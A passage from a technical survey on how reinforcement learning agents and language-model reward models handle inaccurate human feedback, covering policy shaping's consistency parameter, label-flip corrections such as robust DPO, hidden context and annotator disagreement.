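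In the second half of the experiment, Cederborg and colleagues told 13 people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and told the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The first instruction made the labels considerably less useful, and the second changed their usefulness very little. The researchers also took the labels from the first half and changed only how the agent interpreted silence. Learning improved when the agent counted silence as "good". This was the better interpretation even for people who had been told that silence meant "bad".

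One possible explanation is that people naturally stay silent when they are satisfied, and that instructions don't easily change this habit. But the moves in the videos were already better than random. When the researchers discarded the human labels and marked every move "good", the agent did significantly better than when they marked every move "bad". Counting silence as approval would therefore have helped somewhat, whatever people meant by it. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge this and say that settling the question would require tasks with a different balance of good and bad moves.

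Other studies give stronger evidence that silence can carry information. Loftin (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, reports user studies where trainers followed a variety of strategies, and some trainers used a lack of feedback to show whether an action was correct. Algorithms that modelled these strategies learned a simple task faster than ones that treated feedback as a number. Loftin and Roberts (2016) report that some people tend to reward explicitly and others to punish explicitly. Interpreting silence the same way for everyone would therefore be wrong for one group or the other, and C can't correct this because it describes only the labels people give.

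### Mistakes that repeat

One of the 2013 reviewers worried about teachers whose inconsistency is systematic. Psychologists often train an animal in stages. To teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. At each new stage, the trainer deliberately stops rewarding behaviour that earned a reward before. The reviewer asked how Advise would handle such feedback, which an expert trainer might well give.

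Griffith and colleagues replied that the labels would guide exploration. Early praise would draw the agent towards the right part of the task, where it would learn from the environment's own reward how to behave once the praise stopped. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the reward, not C, to correct the labels. Advise never discounts old labels. If a teacher praises a move ten times early on and then stops giving feedback, the net count stays at 10, and with C = 0.8 the odds in favour of that move stay at 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The agent's own experience has to outweigh those odds before it favours a different move. None of the 2013 experiments included a teacher whose standard changed.

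A teacher who always misjudges the same situations causes a similar problem. At C = 0.8, five labels on one move would all be wrong only about three times in ten thousand if their errors were independent. If the teacher misunderstands the state, all five will be wrong every time, but Advise will still calculate odds of about a thousand to one that they are right.

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Schaertl Short and Thomaz, 2020) included this kind of error in its experiments. One of its examples is a person who doesn't understand a robot's joint limits and so gives bad advice only near them. The paper's algorithm, REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), checks feedback against the reward that the agent eventually collects. For each combination of state, action and label, it records the highest total reward of any attempt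 in which that combination occurred. It then rescales these totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The rescaled total is the trust in a positive label, and one minus that total is the trust in a negative label. REPaIR keeps labels with high trust, reverses those with very low trust and drops the rest.

Suppose that the recorded totals range from −110 to 90, and that the best attempt containing a certain move scored 84. The move is then 194/200, or 0.97, of the way up the range, so praise for it has a trust of 0.97 and criticism has a trust of 0.03. With the thresholds the researchers used for policy shaping, 0.05 and 0.35, REPaIR would keep the praise and turn the criticism into praise. If the best attempt had scored −60, the move would be 0.25 of the way up, and REPaIR would drop any praise and keep any criticism.

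The main test was a simulated task in which an agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. The researchers gave correct feedback on a percentage of states, chosen at random, and incorrect feedback on the rest. They compared ordinary policy shaping, at ten fixed values of C from 0.01 to 0.99, with policy shaping that used REPaIR and a C of 0.8.

| States with correct feedback | Fixed values that REPaIR beat | No significant difference | Fixed values that beat REPaIR |
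|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Several fixed values did better than REPaIR when the teacher was right in every state or wrong in every state. This is expected, because an agent with one fixed value can trust every label or reverse every label. It can't trust the labels in some states and reverse them in others, and REPaIR beat all ten fixed values when 40% of the states had correct feedback. However, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report that REPaIR improved on learning without feedback only when at least 60% of the states had correct labels, so at 40% ignoring the teacher might have worked just as well.

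The results at 80% are more encouraging for a fixed C. Although mistakes repeated in a fifth of the states, two of the ten values beat REPaIR, which is designed to find such mistakes. The researchers note that ordinary policy shaping did best when C matched the actual quality of the feedback. REPaIR's advantage is that the designer doesn't need to know that quality beforehand, but its two thresholds still need tuning for each task and algorithm.

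They also tried REPaIR on a robot arm that was learning to grasp a cup. The feedback came from a camera system, and the gripper completely blocked its view of the cup in a quarter of the positions. Over five runs each, REPaIR averaged 1,788 on a measure of total reward, compared with 1,680 for policy shaping with C = 0.8 and 1,027 with C = 0.2. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44). No person gave labels in either experiment, so the results show what happens when errors depend on the state, but they don't show how often people make such errors.

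REPaIR also needs a correct reward function. Its designers point out that without such extra information, an agent with an imperfect teacher cannot tell what behaviour is wanted. Scherf (2022) used additional clues in a study with 28 people who advised an agent in a simulated grid and in robotic sorting tasks. The algorithm checked whether a person's advice was consistent, whether it proved good in retrospect, and whether the person's behaviour suggested uncertainty. It outperformed a baseline that assumed the same reliability in every state. An algorithm needs some measure of success to judge advice in retrospect, but not to look for contradictions and signs of hesitation.

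## What corresponds to the consistency parameter in a reward model, and does it work there?

The nearest counterpart of C in a reward model is 1 − ε, where the flip rate ε is the probability that a preference label is reversed. The standard Bradley–Terry loss has no such parameter, but one of the earliest deep reward models included a similar one.

### A 5% floor on mistakes

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a person chooses the worse of two clips falls from about 1 in 20 at a score gap of 3 points to about 1 in 22,000 at a gap of 10. But someone who presses the wrong key once in fifty comparisons will make that mistake on easy pairs too.

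Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in 2017 by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Their reason was that people make some errors at a constant rate, which doesn't fall to zero however different the two clips are. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept the assumption and wrote it as a formula, in which P is the Bradley–Terry probability:

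adjusted probability = 0.9 × P + 0.05

Half of all random answers are correct, so a 10% chance of a random answer adds a 5% chance of a wrong one. The adjusted probability therefore stays between 0.05 and 0.95, and policy shaping's C is at most 0.95. C is lower on close pairs, where the Bradley–Terry model already predicts mistakes.

The floor limits how far one surprising label can move the scores. A label that contradicts a gap of 3 points pulls the scores back with a strength of 0.95 under the ordinary loss and 0.44 under the adjusted one. At a gap of 5 points the strengths are 0.99 and 0.11, and at 10 points they are 1.00 and less than 0.001. Under the adjusted loss, a label that contradicts a very large gap therefore has almost no effect. Ibarz and colleagues wanted this, to keep the model from overfitting to mistaken preferences. But if the large gap is itself wrong, a correct label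 can hardly fix it.

Christiano and colleagues found the adjustment helpful in early experiments, but their published tests, which remove parts of the method one at a time, don't include a version without it. They also assumed the 10% rather than measuring it. In later experiments with human annotators, Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates between 5% and 10%. The 5% floor is at the bottom of that range. Matching the top would require assuming that people answer at random 20% of the time.

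### Temperature, flips and inattention

The 2017 formula combines two kinds of noise that researchers also use separately. One depends on the score gap and the other doesn't.

Noise that depends on the gap has a parameter of its own, β, which multiplies the gap:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

Researchers call β the rationality constant, and its inverse is the temperature. At β = 0 (an infinite temperature), the annotator is equally likely to choose either response. As β grows, the annotator chooses the higher-scoring response more reliably. A reward model doesn't need a separate β because the scale of its scores has the same effect. Doubling every score and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

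With a constant flip rate, the annotator always knows which response is better, but the recorded label is wrong with probability ε, whatever the gap. This is how Advise models a teacher, with C = 1 − ε. In the combined model, the annotator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and the label may then be flipped. The table gives the probability that the recorded label favours the higher-scoring response.

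| Noise model | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 | Gap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, β = 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Bradley–Terry, β = 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Constant flip rate, ε = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both, β = 1 and ε = 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

A higher temperature makes the annotator less reliable on every pair, but the error rate still approaches zero as the reward gap between the two responses grows, so only a flip rate leaves errors on the easiest pairs.

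*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated teachers to test agents that learn from preferences. The program has settings for both β and ε. It can also make a teacher short-sighted, so that the end of a clip counts most, or let the teacher skip pairs and declare ties. The standard teachers change one setting at a time, so none of them combines the two kinds of noise, as the 2017 formula does. The "Stoc" teacher has β = 1 and no flips. The "Mistake" teacher judges perfectly, but the program reverses 10% of the labels, so C = 0.9 exactly as policy shaping defines it.

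Inattention leads to the same mathematics. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe an annotator who considers a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If a careful annotator would prefer A with probability p, the label favours A with probability

η × p + (1 − η)/2

This is the combined model with η = 1 − 2ε, and the 2017 assumption is the case η = 0.9. When every careful annotator would choose A, the label is correct with probability C = (1 + η)/2. An annotator who pays attention to 80% of pairs (η = 0.8) has a C of 0.9 on such clear-cut pairs. On a pair where careful annotators split 60 to 40, the same person sides with the majority only 58% of the time, and most of the disagreement isn't caused by inattention.

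On close pairs, a flip rate and a higher temperature have almost the same effect. At a gap of 0.5, the better response wins about 57% of the labels either with β = 1 and ε = 0.2 or with β = 0.6 and no flips. The two models differ clearly only on easy pairs. At a gap of 6, the first gives 80% and the second 97%. How well a flip rate can be estimated therefore depends on how many easy pairs the dataset contains. Liu and colleagues estimated how strongly people would favour one response in four public datasets, and in three of them the preference was vague for most pairs.

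### What random flips do to the scores

The effect of symmetric flips follows from counting the ways to get a label. Let p be the probability that the label favours A before any flip. The recorded label favours A if the original did and no flip occurred, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or if the original favoured B and a flip reversed it, which has probability ε(1 − p). Adding the two gives the observed probability:

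q = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

Subtracting one half from both sides shows the effect more clearly:

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Flips shrink every majority's margin above 50% by the same factor. At ε = 0.2 the factor is 0.6, so a 90% majority for A becomes 74% and a 60% majority becomes 56%. The majority stays on the same side while ε is below 0.5. It disappears at 0.5 and reverses above 0.5, just as a label's weight in Advise turns negative when C is below 0.5.

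The size of the score gap is more easily distorted. With many labels for a pair, a Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of log(q/(1 − q)). Since q can't exceed 1 − ε, the gap can't exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 1.39 at ε = 0.2. At that noise level, a true gap of 0.5 is fitted as 0.30, a gap of 1 as 0.57, a gap of 3 as 1.22 and a gap of 6 as 1.38. Small gaps shrink to about 0.6 of their true size, and large ones end up close to the 1.39 limit.

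| C | Flip rate ε | Attention η | Largest fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 2.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 2.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 1.39 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.41 |

The ceiling equals log(C/(1 − C)), the log-odds that a single label is correct, which is also the weight of one label in Advise. But in Advise the weights add up, so three net labels at C = 0.8 give log-odds of 4.16, while in a Bradley–Terry model even a thousand labels on the same pair give a gap of at most 1.39. Advise treats repeated labels as accumulating evidence about a fixed fact. The Bradley–Terry model instead predicts the share of labels A will win, so its prediction should stay at 80% if A keeps winning 80% of them.

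The shrunken gaps matter when developers train the language model. For the usual objective, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/k), where k sets the strength of the drift penalty, and then rescales. With k = 1, a true gap of 6 should raise the odds of the better response about 400-fold, but the fitted gap of 1.38 raises them only 4-fold. A weaker drift penalty would stretch all the gaps by the same factor, but the small gaps need stretching by 1.7 and the gap of 6 by 4.4. If developers choose k to correct the small gaps, the language model still gives very bad responses too much probability.

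Flips can change a ranking even though they never change the majority on any pair. Suppose that four responses to one prompt, J, K, L and M, have true scores of 5, 4, 2 and 0. Annotators compare J with M, K with L, and L with M many times, but never J with K. At ε = 0.2, the fitted gap between J and M shrinks from 5 to 1.36. The gaps between K and L and between L and M each shrink from 2 to 0.99, which puts K 1.97 above M. K therefore ranks above J, because flips shrink the large gap far more than the two moderate ones. More labels on the same three pairs won't correct the order.

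This reversal can't happen if annotators compare every response with every other equally often. A Bradley–Terry fit then ranks the responses by their total number of wins, and flips move every response's share of wins towards one half by the same factor, so the order stays the same. Preference datasets are rarely that balanced. The problem also takes another form in reward models, because one set of network weights has to fit easy and difficult pairs from thousands of prompts at once. How often this reverses rankings in real reward models is an open question.

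### Three ways to correct for flips

A designer who knows ε can build the flips into the prediction, as was done in 2017. The model calculates p from the scores, converts it to q = (1 − 2ε)p + ε, and compares q with the labels. With plenty of labels, the best fit then has the right p, so the ceiling disappears. In the example with four responses, the fitted scores would return to 5, 4, 2 and 0.

Label smoothing is a similar idea that changes the label instead of the prediction. A label for A becomes a target of 1 − ε for A and ε for B:

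smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × loss(recorded label) + ε × loss(reversed label)

At ε = 0.05, label smoothing is like treating every label as 90% choice and 10% tie. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) attributes its use in direct preference optimisation to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, who called the method conservative DPO. Smoothing discourages extreme scores, but instead of undoing flips, it has the same effect as randomly flipping labels a second time at the same rate. If every label should favour A and ε is 0.2, flips reduce A's share to 80%, and smoothing then reduces the average target to 68%. The ceiling on the score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

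Chowdhury and colleagues propose robust DPO, which has a minus sign where smoothing has a plus:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(recorded label) − ε × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

Its average over random flips equals the loss on the correct label. To see why, call that loss a and the loss on the reversed label b.

1. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct, and the robust loss is [(1 − ε)a − εb] / (1 − 2ε).
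2. With probability ε the recorded label is wrong, so a and b change places, and the robust loss is [(1 − ε)b − εa] / (1 − 2ε).
3. In the average of the two cases, b appears once with −ε(1 − ε) and once with +ε(1 − ε), so it cancels.
4. What remains is a × [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε). The square bracket equals 1 − 2ε, which leaves a.

In the earlier example of a score gap of 1.5, a is 0.20 and b is 1.70. At ε = 0.2, the robust loss is −0.30 when the label is correct and 2.20 when it is flipped, and the weighted average is 0.20. At the same flip rate, the ordinary loss averages 0.50 and the smoothed loss averages 0.68.

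The table shows how each loss changes the scores in the same example. A label widens the gap of 1.5 if its number is positive and narrows it if the number is negative. The last column gives the average when 80% of labels are correct.

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.18 | −0.82 | −0.02 |
| Smoothed | −0.02 | −0.62 | −0.14 |
| Flips in the prediction | +0.13 | −0.29 | +0.05 |
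| Robust | +0.52 | −1.15 | +0.18 |

With clean labels the average would be +0.18, and the robust loss matches it exactly. The gap is already above the ordinary loss's ceiling, so that loss narrows it slightly, and smoothing narrows it faster. Including label flips in the prediction still moves the gap in the right direction, but each label has a much smaller effect.

Chowdhury and colleagues criticise both label smoothing and the corrected prediction for biasing the loss. Both do, but the bias is less serious in the corrected prediction, because the correct scores still give the best fit. Robust DPO and the corrected prediction are both sound corrections, but the experiments compare robust DPO with smoothing and not with the corrected prediction, so they don't show which of the two sound corrections works better.

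The robust loss needs more data because each label has a larger effect on it. According to Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, training needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels when they are flipped with probability ε as when they are all clean. That is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4. Lowering C from 0.8 to 0.55 multiplies the number of labels needed by 36, close to the factor of 41 by which the average evidence per label falls in Advise.

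Pairs with only one label are also a problem, because the guarantee concerns an average over many flips. If the network can fit each pair separately, widening the gap in favour of the recorded label always lowers the robust loss. At ε = 0.2, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap never falls below 0.33, even when the label is wrong, whereas under the ordinary loss it approaches zero as the gap grows. The proofs keep the gap from growing indefinitely by limiting the size of the model's parameters. In practice, the designer has to rely on early stopping, the limits of the network or some other restraint.

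Robust DPO and Advise therefore handle an unreliable annotator in opposite ways. A lower C in Advise reduces the weight of each label, because a few doubtful labels justify only a weak belief, whereas a higher ε in robust DPO increases that weight to offset the way flipped labels shrink the average. Label smoothing is closer to Advise. For a pair with one label, its target is a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), the same log-odds that Advise calculates. The two differ when a pair has several labels, because at C = 0.8 the smoothed target stays at 0.80 however many labels agree, while Advise's estimate rises with each one.

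### Experiments with injected noise

As with policy shaping, researchers usually test these methods on labels with an error rate they set themselves. Ibarz and colleagues did this with simulated annotators on nine Atari games. Mistake rates of 5% to 10%, similar to those of their human annotators, had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards are rare in that game, so many pairs of clips contain no reward and relatively few labels are informative.

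Christiano and colleagues found that a set of human labels in Atari games was often about as useful as a set of error-free synthetic labels 40% smaller. A flip rate of 0.1 would have a similar effect, equivalent to losing about 36% of the labels, if the data requirement for robust DPO applied to their method. But they also suggest other causes, including disagreement between contractors and an uneven rate of labeling.

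In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, two leading algorithms did fairly well in simulated walking and robotic tasks when the teacher's labels were correct. Both often did poorly with the "Mistake" teacher, whose C was 0.9, and with the "Stoc" teacher. The researchers then tried to reduce the effect of the "Mistake" teacher's errors on one of the algorithms in a walking task, but the gains were marginal. They say their method follows the 2017 and 2018 Atari papers, but it changes the labels to 0.9 × label + 0.05, whereas the formula in the 2018 paper changes the prediction. Their result is therefore evidence about label smoothing at half the true flip rate, not about the original correction.

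Chowdhury and colleagues used a much higher flip rate. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The training set had 10,000 pairs that differed clearly in sentiment, with 40% of the labels reversed at random, so C was 0.6. The table gives the average true reward after training.

| Training method | Clean labels | Flipped, ordinary loss | Flipped, smoothed | Flipped, robust |
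|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The robust loss did best with both training methods. Smoothing made DPO worse, as the derivation predicts, but it improved the reward model. The paper describes the two sets of results as similar and doesn't discuss this difference. Smoothing may have helped the reward model by keeping it from giving extreme scores that reinforcement learning could exploit.

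These conditions suited the robust loss because the flips were random and symmetric, as its formula assumes, and the task was easy. The bound implies that 10,000 noisy labels at ε = 0.4 are about as informative as 400 clean ones, so a near-perfect score suggests that the task needs very few labels.

The same researchers also trained on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) without adding noise. They tried flip rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the robust loss, and 0.1 worked best. Other language models judged the responses. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing. The methods ranked in the same order with GPT-2-large, but the differences were smaller. The paper gives no margins of error.

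A more recent paper, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), uses datasets whose labels also record how strong a preference is, on seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Its reward model learns thresholds along with the scores, and these divide the possible score gaps into seven ranges, one for each level. Trained on the original labels, the best version with Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.843 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

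They then replaced some labels with random ones. The model performed as well as before with a quarter of the labels random, and still learned something useful with half random. For two-way labels, these conditions would correspond to a C of 0.875 and 0.75, but with seven levels a random label can also be a tie. If half the labels are random and the replacements are spread evenly over the levels, about 21% of pairs with a clear preference get a label on the wrong side and 7% get a tie.

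In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels by one level instead. Even after they had moved every label, the RewardBench average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846. This noise is much milder, because a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

RewardBench is also not very sensitive to random noise. It checks only which response has the higher score, and symmetric flips mostly preserve that order while shrinking the gaps between scores. A reward model's gaps could lose most of their size without changing its RewardBench average, even though they affect the language model that developers train with it.

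The original labels in such experiments already contain mistakes, so the true flip rate is higher than the injected one. If both kinds of error are random, their values of 1 − 2ε multiply. With an original flip rate of 0.1 and an injected rate of 0.125, the product is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the total flip rate is 0.2.

One method that Afsharrad and colleagues used for comparison replaces the single ε with several. It smooths each label according to the stated strength of the preference, for example with targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 from the strongest preference to the weakest. This assumes that people are more often right when they report a strong preference. Among six methods trained on the same dataset, it had the lowest RewardBench average with Llama-3.1-8B and the highest with Zephyr-7B. Someone still has to choose the four numbers, and the same four may not suit every model.

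### Flagged labels and flip rates

Outside such experiments, nobody knows the true flip rate, and published estimates for the same data can differ widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an "estimated noise ratio" of 39% for HH-RLHF, although robust DPO worked best on that dataset with ε = 0.1. The paper's figures for other datasets range from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 48% for SHP.

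These percentages are the share of samples flagged by Cleanlab, software that detects labels that look implausible given a trained model's predictions. A flagged label may be wrong, but the model may also be wrong, or the case may be close enough that people reasonably disagree. Pan and colleagues also use a separate score for each response. Comparisons don't supply such scores, because the loser of a strong pair may be better than the winner of a weak one. A detector could flag both responses even though the annotator chose correctly.

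If 39% were the flip rate, C would be 0.61, training would need about 20 times as many labels as with clean data, and no reward model could agree with more than 61% of held-out labels, except by luck. The 0.1 in the robust DPO experiment was the best-performing of four settings, so it isn't a count of errors either. A setting can perform well for reasons other than matching the true error rate.

Pan and colleagues doubt that one rate can describe a preference dataset, because complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement than simple ones. The combined model accounts for part of this, since its Bradley–Terry component predicts more errors on close pairs. It doesn't account for pairs that differ greatly in quality but are hard for people to judge, such as a correct proof and a subtly flawed one. Pan and colleagues' method compares each label with the model's predictions for similar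 responses and leaves out the samples that fit worst, rather than correcting for flips. The designer therefore has to choose what share of the data to keep instead of supplying a flip rate.

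## When annotators contradict others or themselves, is that error?

Advise and the corrections for flipped labels all assume that every item has a correct answer. In Pac-Man this is usually safe, because stepping into the ghost is bad no matter who judges it. But a comparison between two responses to a prompt may have no correct answer. Suppose that 100 annotators compare a short response, A, with a long one, B, and 60 choose A because they like short responses. Nobody has made a mistake. If Advise treated each choice as a label for or against A, the net count would be 20 in favor of A. With C = 0.6, the odds that A is "correct" would be 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, which is a probability of 99.97%.

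A correction for flips makes the same mistake. At ε = 0.4, random flips would turn a unanimous preference into a 60% majority, so the corrected estimate is that all 100 annotators prefer A. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss does better here because it fits a score gap of 0.41, which predicts that 60% of annotators will choose A, however many labels there are. But a language model trained on those scores can still end up serving only the majority, because with a weak drift penalty (k = 0.1), this gap multiplies the odds of the short response by 58.

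### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call information "hidden context" if it affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes who the annotator is, which instructions they followed and any momentary lapse, so random error and differences in taste both count as hidden context.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit by reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant benefits users by 3.2 points on average, but the answer without it wins 80% of the comparisons. The reward model therefore learns to score that answer higher,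 even though every annotator reported their preference accurately.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to balanced comparisons ranks responses by their share of wins, even with hidden context. This voting rule, called Borda count, weights every vote equally, however much the voter cares. The ranking still matches the average benefit if hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every response. Small random misjudgements of quality meet that condition. The grant example doesn't, because income changes the value of one answer far more than the other.

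Comparisons alone can't fix this. Suppose the 60 annotators who chose A would each gain 1 point from it. If the other 40 would each gain 1 point from B, A is better on average. If they would each gain 10, B is better, but the labels are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that turns comparisons into scores will, for some population, rank options wrongly by average benefit. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, also criticise RLHF and DPO for relying on two-way comparisons and often assuming that annotators have the same preferences.

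A reward model can at least detect that hidden context is present. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They used HH-RLHF, in which some annotators were instructed to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, so neither group was wrong when their choices conflicted. The text could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two together.

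Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels made the reward model more likely to favor harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving such answers. A standard reward model trained on all the labels scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 25% of the jailbreaks tested, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. When the researchers used the bottom of the predicted range as the score, the rate for the combined data fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

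Hidden context causes another problem when users write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like detailed answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their labels could learn to favor jargon in any answer to a niche question, even though the preference comes from the experts rather than the topic. A layperson who asked the same question would then get an answer they can't follow.

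### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how much real disagreement comes from mistakes. They used two datasets that keep each annotator's judgement: MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause.

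| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
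| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes. Only the last row clearly involves a fact an annotator could miss, and even there two annotators may notice the same error but differ on how much it matters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that personal preference, not annotator error, explains most disagreements.

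This evidence is good but indirect. The researchers inferred the causes from the text and didn't ask the annotators. When three of the researchers classified the same examples, they agreed moderately. They also left out pairs with only slight preferences, where annotators are most likely to waver at random, so their conclusion applies to the sharper disagreements.

Reward models don't reflect this difference well. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, and its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and still differed by 1.22 points when they diverged.

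Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which is 0 if annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators judged each of 175 pairs of dialogues. They agreed 47% of the time when "about the same" was an option (kappa 0.19) and 65% of the time on pairs where neither used it (kappa 0.30). With two options, chance alone gives about 50% agreement, so 65% is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

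None of these figures is an error rate. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that repeated labels can separate lasting differences between annotators from each annotator's own inconsistency. Suppose each annotator has a fixed probability of choosing A for a given pair. Then the rate at which two different annotators disagree, minus the rate at which one annotator contradicts themselves, equals twice the variance of that probability across annotators. The table shows three populations in which A gets 60% of the labels.

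| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% | 48 points |
| Half choose A 80% of the time, half 40% | 48% | 40% | 8 points |
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0 points |

With one label from each annotator, the three populations look identical. Telling them apart still doesn't separate taste from error, because a lasting disagreement may come from a false belief that only some annotators hold.

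### What self-contradiction reveals

Contradicting oneself looks more like error than disagreeing with someone else does. If an annotator judges the same pair twice and the errors are independent, the two labels agree when both are correct or both are wrong, so

self-agreement = C² + (1 − C)²

If s is the observed self-agreement, this equation can be solved for C:

C = (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

The plus sign assumes that the annotator is right more often than not. If s is below 0.5, no value of C fits.

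*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test, from October 2026, of whether annotators contradict themselves. Participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to facts about their lives and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Same response preferred again | Self-agreement | Implied C |
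|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.71 |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.85 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.80 |

The overall C of 0.80 is too imprecise for its match with the moderate teacher in the 2013 Pac-Man experiments to mean much. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true self-agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, which corresponds to a C between about 0.68 and 0.87. The uncertainty is greater than that because the comparisons come from only ten people. The gap between slight and strong preferences is 15 points, with a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance.

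Ties probably make the implied C too low. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a repeated comparison with that answer seems to count as a mismatch. If 11 of the 24 mismatches were ties, people chose the same side in 51 of the remaining 64 comparisons, and C rises to 0.89. Some participants may also have remembered their first answers, which would make the estimate too high.

"Correct" here also means only that a choice matches the person's own stable preference, because participants chose the answer they would rather receive to their own question. The retest can estimate how often that happens, but it can't detect a mistake that someone makes consistently. Suppose an annotator slips at random on 10% of labels and also holds a false belief that reverses their judgement on 20% of all pairs. Their self-agreement is 82%, which implies C = 0.9. But only 74% of their labels are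 correct, because on the pairs affected by the false belief they are right only when they slip.

If two annotators share a value of C, the same formula would give C = 0.77 from the 65% agreement in the dialogue study. Two language models used as judges agreed with individual annotators 76% of the time on pairs without ties, which is almost what the formula would predict if the judges were always right. The figures would be much the same if nobody had made a mistake and the judges simply followed the majority's taste, so this match is not good evidence for a fixed C.

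### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators' answers don't reflect any preference. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 finding by political scientist Philip Converse that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

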